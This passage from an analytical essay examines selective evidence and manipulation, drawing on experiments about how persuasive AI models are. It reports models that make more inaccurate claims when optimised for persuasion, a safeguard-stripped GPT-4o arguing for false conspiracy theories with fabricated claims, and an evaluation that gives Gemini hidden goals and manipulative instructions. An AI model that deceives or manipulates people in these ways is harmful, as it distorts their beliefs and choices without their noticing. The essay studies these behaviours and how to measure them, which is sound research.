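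In another version, a journalist replaces the propagandist and tries to be fair. In each round he reports one result in favour of each treatment. The policy makers still move towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when he reports two results at random. He isn't a manipulator, because he isn't trying to sway them either way. But the results he reports are a poor guide because he chooses them according to what they show.

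Selective sharing can also use real findings rather than chance ones. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper's research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer. His methods were sound and the link was real. The research was useful to the industry because it drew attention to another cause of lung cancer. Readers who concluded that asbestos was dangerous reasoned well, but the industry hoped they would also conclude that tobacco was less dangerous.

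### People who know the rule and forget it

Disclosing how the evidence was chosen would solve the problem if hearers went wrong only because they didn't know the selection rule. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested people who did know the rule. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side of that guess, adding others if needed so that there were at least three. Participants could start only after correctly answering questions about this rule, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

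In one round, most participants first saw 150, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. The average of these four numbers is 130. But two numbers were missing, and both had to be low because the computer showed every high one. Low numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. The median answer from the 74 people in this condition was 120. A comparison group of 38 also saw a 70 in place of each missing low number and a 130 in place of each missing high one, and their median answer was 110.

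Enke put the answers on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is the answer of someone who averages only the numbers on the screen. Across all the rounds, people who saw only the selected numbers scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the comparison group, depending on the analysis. Only about half of the participants answered consistently enough to have a stable method, but 87 percent of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely, rather than correcting partly.

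Most participants could make the correction. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 percent got it right. Many of them seem not to have thought of the missing numbers. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown reduced the median score from 0.5 to 0.1, and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3. Feedback on earlier rounds made no noticeable difference.

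This task was abstract, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong neglect of selection in an investment game where players could learn from other people's outcomes. Readers of leaflets are probably not much more careful than people who were paid for correct answers.

Enke's participants also failed by the internal standard, because they knew the rule and did not use it. So a note explaining how a sender chose his evidence may help much less than one would hope. Suppose the drug representative prints his rule at the bottom of the page because his lawyers insist, knowing that most buyers will read it and carry on as before. Under Breakey's condition, he is probably not manipulating Ruth, since she has every reason to expect the omission. But he is still counting on her to misread the evidence, which can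 count as manipulation on an account that combines bad reasoning with an intention to exploit it. A representative who wrote "seven other studies exist, and you should ask about them" would have a much better defence.

### Arguments that the hearer can check

Some messages support their conclusions equally well no matter how someone chose them. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) asks why mathematicians refuse to publish certain arguments that are extremely likely to be right. He thinks they want proofs to be "transferable", meaning that an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step.

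One of his examples is a test for prime numbers. To test a large number N, one picks a smaller number and does a quick calculation with the two. A particular result never occurs if N is prime, but occurs for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers if N is not prime. So if N is not prime, the chance that none of ten smaller numbers picked at random gives this result is at most one in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

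But if N isn't prime, up to a quarter of the smaller numbers may fail to show it. Someone who wanted to pass N off as prime could search for ten of these and publish them. A reader could repeat all ten calculations, find them correct and still be wrong about N. As the blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012) points out, she has to trust that the author did not cherry-pick the numbers. She is in the same position as Ruth with her three studies.

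If a single smaller number does give the result, however, N is definitely not prime. The author may have tried a thousand numbers before he found this one, and he may have had money at stake. But the reader can do the calculation herself, so his choosing the number for its effect doesn't make her reasoning any worse.

The flood-barrier leaflet contains both kinds of support. If a voter can check that the barrier would be higher than the last flood and that the school is behind it, she can conclude that it would have kept that flood out of the school, whoever wrote the leaflet. To conclude that the town should build the barrier, she also has to believe that no stronger objection exists. She can check this too, at least in part, if the leaflet sets out the objections and she can assess them. But if she infers it from the fact that the leaflet mentions none, she is relying on how somebody chose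 what to print. If the leaflet came from an engineer who would have mentioned a serious objection, the omission is some evidence that there isn't one. It is no evidence if the leaflet came from the campaign and the campaign would have left objections out whenever that won more votes. So although the two leaflets are identical and support the conclusion about the school equally well, the engineer's can give her better grounds for her vote.

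The hearer also has to be good at checking. Suppose she catches nine bad arguments out of ten, and a sender has twenty bad arguments with unrelated flaws. The chance that at least one would get past her is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If he can find it by testing all twenty on readers very like her, he can send her only that one. She will check it carefully and find nothing wrong, although the same care would probably have caught a bad argument he had picked at random. Before she relies on her failure to find a mistake, she needs to know how many arguments he tried.

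## What experiments with persuasive AI show

Testing twenty arguments on people very like the hearer used to be slow and expensive. Now a language model, a program that generates text, can write twenty arguments in a few seconds, and a second model can estimate which of them will persuade a particular person most. Researchers have tried this on tens of thousands of people. The leaflet cases left open whether messages chosen for their persuasiveness tend to persuade by giving people good reasons. These experiments provide evidence on that factual question, but not on what "manipulation" means.

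### Sending the best of twelve replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers measured a model's effect by comparing the final ratings of participants who talked to it with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

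The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be to the reader. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness.

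A system that uses a reward model in this way selects messages only for their effect. It resembles the program that sorted the flood-barrier leaflets, but it chooses again at each turn and relies on a prediction rather than a count of pledges. Truth and soundness help a message only if the reward model has learned that they persuade people.

Imitation made hardly any difference. Picking replies with the reward model raised the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points on average. The effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model. The commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been more alike, giving the reward model less to choose between.

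### What the winning replies had in common

The researchers had told each model to use one of eight strategies. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the hearer's moral values and drawing out the hearer's views at length before arguing both did worse than this plain instruction. The researchers also counted the factual claims in each conversation, meaning checkable statements, whether true or not. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim per conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

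Across all conditions in the three experiments, the density of claims explained 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect. Among models trained by commercial developers, it explained 75 percent. These figures describe differences between conditions, such as one strategy and another, not how much of any person's change of mind came from facts.

The density of claims also seems to explain little of the reward model's effect. For the openly available models, selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points a claim, those account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The 0.3 comes from comparing strategies and may be too low for these models. But unless it is several times too low, the reward model was mostly selecting for something else, possibly clearer reasons, better-chosen facts or a more flattering tone. In Sober's terms, there was selection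 of replies with more claims, but perhaps not mainly selection for having more claims.

### What happened to accuracy

Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, meaning that a model with web search rated them above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the claims, and their ratings agreed closely with the model's. But accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent when it used other strategies. Selection by the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training by imitation raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models detectably more persuasive.

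The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, strategy and training. These moved people 15.9 points and contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. So participants in these 500 conversations heard roughly three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

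This doesn't show that the inaccurate claims caused the persuasion. Telling a model to make up information made it no more persuasive, and across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable additional effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. Hackenburg and colleagues think that the inaccuracy may be a by-product of saying more. Their direct test was weak, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The by-product explanation is also only partly reassuring, because a false claim may still persuade as well as a true one, which would mean that the hearer isn't telling them apart.

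### Debaters who can't type fast enough

A later set of experiments supports this worry. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points. The models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

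The models wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made the models write at about the debaters' speed and length. The slowed models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage disappeared. The measured difference between them and debaters who had spent a further eight hours with a coaching tool was zero, although a difference of about 1.6 points in either direction would also fit the data.

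Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Participants showed very little sign of noticing which claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up". They also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

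Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims persuade more people, and say that their data can't separate them. For our purposes they are very different:

- **Each claim adds a little support.** A hearer who moves a little with each claim may be reasoning well, provided that the claims are true and nobody has picked them to suit one side. But these models argued for one side on purpose. If a model could find 37 claims for either side, the fact that it found 37 for this one is no evidence at all.
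- **One of the claims happens to suit the hearer.** The conversation then works like the search through twenty bad arguments for one that she will miss. Whether she has reasoned well depends on whether the claim that won her over is a good reason or only one she is bad at checking.
- **The hearer takes a long list as a sign of a strong case.** She is then responding to the number of arguments and not to what they say.

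The models' speed could also have impaired people's reasoning by leaving them less time to think of objections. The researchers consider this possibility and note that beliefs people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. When they asked participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About 14 percent of the models' effect therefore remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans', which is the opposite of what one would expect if the models had hurried people into agreement. However, the human persuaders' true remaining effect could have been as high as 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original, so this is weak evidence that the models' hearers had thought things through.

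Asking hearers about the conversation doesn't settle the matter either. In a final experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, which had instructions to explain concretely what donations achieve, raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm. Afterwards, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, including those about emotion and anticipated regret as well as information. The researchers say these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

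### Taking the facts away

A correlation between claims and persuasion is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the claims. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran such an experiment with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then tried to talk them out of it. The researchers gave 1,290 people different versions of this conversation:

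| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the model argues with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| The model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The model has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

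Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. Without facts, the model told stories, drew analogies and asked participants to think about the victims of the events in question. In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant's theory had about 79 percent of the effect of a whole conversation. People who talked to the model about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs, hardly changed their beliefs.

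This is better evidence that hearers respond to reasons than a count of claims is, but it is incomplete. The model without facts also left out sources, precise details and counterarguments, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this and describe "facts" as a set of properties that go together. Their experiment compares messages full of relevant evidence with messages that contain almost none. It did not test messages full of precise, well-sourced but irrelevant facts, which might also have impressed people.

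The short replies contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, yet worked at least as well. This may not conflict with the debating experiments. If the loss from slowing the debating models depended on the proportion of claims they gave up, the expected loss here would be only about 1.5 points, which is barely consistent with the data. The two groups of researchers also counted claims in different ways. The result suggests that a few well-chosen facts can produce most of the persuasive effect.

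The comparison between a model told to persuade people and one told to inform them is especially relevant to sender-side accounts. On Klenk's account, a system designed only to change beliefs is a candidate for manipulation, while one designed to show people the relevant facts is not. Participants responded to the two in much the same way. The informing model made much less effort to build rapport but relied on evidence about as heavily, which would explain the similar responses if the evidence produced most of the effect. Klenk's account concerns what the sender does, not how hearers respond, so this result can't show that it is wrong.

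Some other findings also suggest that people were thinking about the arguments. Those who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence changed their minds more, although they said so about 12 days after the conversation, which may have influenced their answers. People who already trusted AI also changed their minds more, but the conversations still worked well on people who didn't trust it. Most of those whose belief fell said facts and logic had persuaded them, though people are not always right about why they changed their minds.

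### The same methods in the service of falsehood

Most of the theories in these experiments were probably false, so a participant who became less confident usually ended up nearer the truth. But a method that persuades people of true conclusions may persuade them of false ones just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model that was allowed to lie argue for or against it. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged 91 percent of them false.

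In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Arguing against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on average, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. The difference in size was small enough to be due to chance. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more new information. The results were similar with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, whose safeguards did almost nothing to stop it from arguing for the theories.

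Arguing for the truth more often produced large changes in belief. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. On average, however, the hearers' way of forming beliefs did not favour the truth, so it was unreliable and failed the external standard of good reasoning.

It may still have met the internal standard. Suppose a model falsely tells a participant that a government laboratory has found mind-altering chemicals in aircraft trails. If she has no reason to doubt this, she is right to become more confident that somebody is spraying them. On Noggle's 2025 account, somebody who deliberately gave her that false premise would have manipulated her by inducing a mistake, even though she reasoned carefully. A theorist who looks only at whether she drew sensible conclusions from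 what she heard would find nothing wrong.

In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6. Each participant heard roughly 12 checkable claims relevant to their theory, almost as many as before. But in the arguments for the theories, clearly false claims fell from 23 percent of the total to 6 percent, or from about three per conversation to less than one.

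This result is hard to explain if only the number of claims matters. It also seems to conflict with the political experiments, where a model that made things up was no more persuasive. The difference may come from the subject. A model can find plenty of true claims for either side of an ordinary political question, so false ones add little. There is much less true evidence that a government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails. The instruction to be accurate may also have made the model more cautious in tone, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that caution from the effect of losing the false claims.

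For the remaining 4.6 points, the model had to rely mostly on claims that were not clearly false. The few false claims left may explain some of the rise. The rest would resemble what the drug representative did to Ruth, which a rule against false claims doesn't prevent.

Whether a campaign that keeps its most persuasive messages will keep sound ones depends on how much more persuasive readers find the sound drafts, as the calculation with 100 drafts showed. In these experiments, true and false conclusions did about equally well when the model could lie, so selection by persuasiveness would not have favoured the truth much. When the model was instructed to be accurate, the arguments against the theories had more than twice the effect of the arguments for them, so the restriction on the sender gave the truth an advantage that the hearers' own judgment had not.

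### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

These studies measure persuasion but not manipulation, which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model tried to influence participants' views on a public policy, their choice between two fictitious investment funds, or their choice between two fictitious food supplements.

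They define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This definition combines the two accounts, since "deliberately" requires intent from the sender and the rest requires something to go wrong in the hearer's mind. It leaves out a sound argument that someone chose only because it works. The researchers also hold that manipulation is always harmful in itself, even when it leads to a good result, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate. Gorin's case of the doctor and the depressed patient suggests that manipulation isn't always harmful in itself.

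The definition concerns a process in the hearer, but the researchers measured other things:

| What the researchers varied or measured | How | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | They gave the model a hidden goal, and either told it to use manipulative techniques or didn't | The sender |
| Propensity | They counted replies with at least one of eight "manipulative cues", such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency | The message |
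| Belief change | They checked whether a participant's view became stronger or switched sides | The result in the hearer |
| Behaviour | They offered participants a chance to sign a petition, consult an adviser, or give up or invest bonus money | The result in the hearer |

One advantage of counting cues is that developers can do it before they release a model, but a cue isn't the same as manipulation. A model that accurately describes how many people would drown in the next flood appeals to fear, but it may help a complacent hearer give the danger its proper weight, as Noggle's vivid description of starving children does. Conversely, a model that lists twenty true facts and leaves out the other side may use none of the eight cues. The researchers chose the cues with help from outside experts, who thought them especially important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate, but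 not every use of a cue impairs the hearer's reasoning.

The measures of belief and behaviour have a different limitation, which is that a participant may have changed her mind in response to good reasons as well as to manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call what they measure "persuasive efficacy". They compared the model with cards that participants turned over to read arguments. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows how much more or less a conversation moves people than biased text does, not how manipulation compares with honest advice.

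A higher rate of manipulative cues didn't always come with a larger effect on participants. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a cue when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the instructions made no detectable difference to how many participants changed their views or acted on them. When the model had those instructions, participants discussing investment funds were more likely to move further in the direction they already favoured, and those discussing supplements were more likely to switch sides.

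Participants were persuaded less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it attacked an opposing group or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't show what effect the cues had. The model may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, in which case these appeals would appear in unsuccessful conversations even if they helped a little. Researchers would have to add or remove cues at random to measure their effect.

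The results give some reason not to measure a model's harm by the number of cues it uses. But they don't show that the cues are harmless when they fail to persuade. A person might reasonably object to a model that tried to frighten her out of thinking clearly, even if she saw through the attempt.

### Testing the hearer's reasons

To learn whether hearers respond to reasons, researchers would need to vary the quality of an argument while keeping its style the same. They could write pairs of replies in favour of the flood barrier that match in length, tone, sources and number of figures. The better reply would compare the barrier's height with that of the last flood, while the worse one would give the barrier's height and the weight of its concrete. If the better reply persuaded more people, the quality of its argument would be making a difference, but if both persuaded equally well, people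 would be responding to the presence of figures.

Researchers could then mix both kinds of reply, use a reward model to select the highest-scoring ones, and measure what proportion of those were good arguments. This would directly test whether optimizing for persuasion favours sound reasons. They would have to repeat the test with hard topics, because readers who can see that the weight of the concrete is irrelevant may miss a subtler flaw in an argument about medicine or tax.

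Another test would be to correct a claim and see whether the belief falls. Costello and colleagues did something close to this after their first experiment. They told the people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The reversal is encouraging, but the drop below the starting level means that the second conversation did more than correct the false claims. People had also learned that the model had deceived them and had heard new arguments against the theory.

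A cleaner test would ask participants which claim had mattered most to them. The researchers would then correct that claim for half the participants and a less important one for the rest, without adding new arguments. If participants' beliefs rested on the claims they named, those beliefs should weaken more in the first group. Both groups would learn that the model had made a mistake, so a general loss of trust couldn't explain the difference. A small change would not necessarily show bad reasoning, since someone who has heard 37 claims may still have good grounds for the belief after losing one. Including a group that never heard the claim would show how much it had originally strengthened the belief.

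The effect of disclosing how the system chose a message is harder to test well. When Costello and colleagues told people that the AI would try to change their minds, its effect fell by an estimated 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Their experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. They also disclosed only the AI's aim, not that a system had written many replies and sent the one most likely to work, or that it could have argued the other side as fluently.

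An experiment that told hearers how the system picked its messages would need both proofs that hearers can check for themselves and lists of favourable facts, because only the lists should become less persuasive after that disclosure. Hearers who discounted both equally would be reacting to the word "AI" or to the idea of being targeted. Hearers who discounted neither might be failing to account for how the facts were selected, as many of Enke's participants did. Reminding them to think about the facts the system had left out would help show whether they had considered the selection and dismissed it, or had never thought about it.
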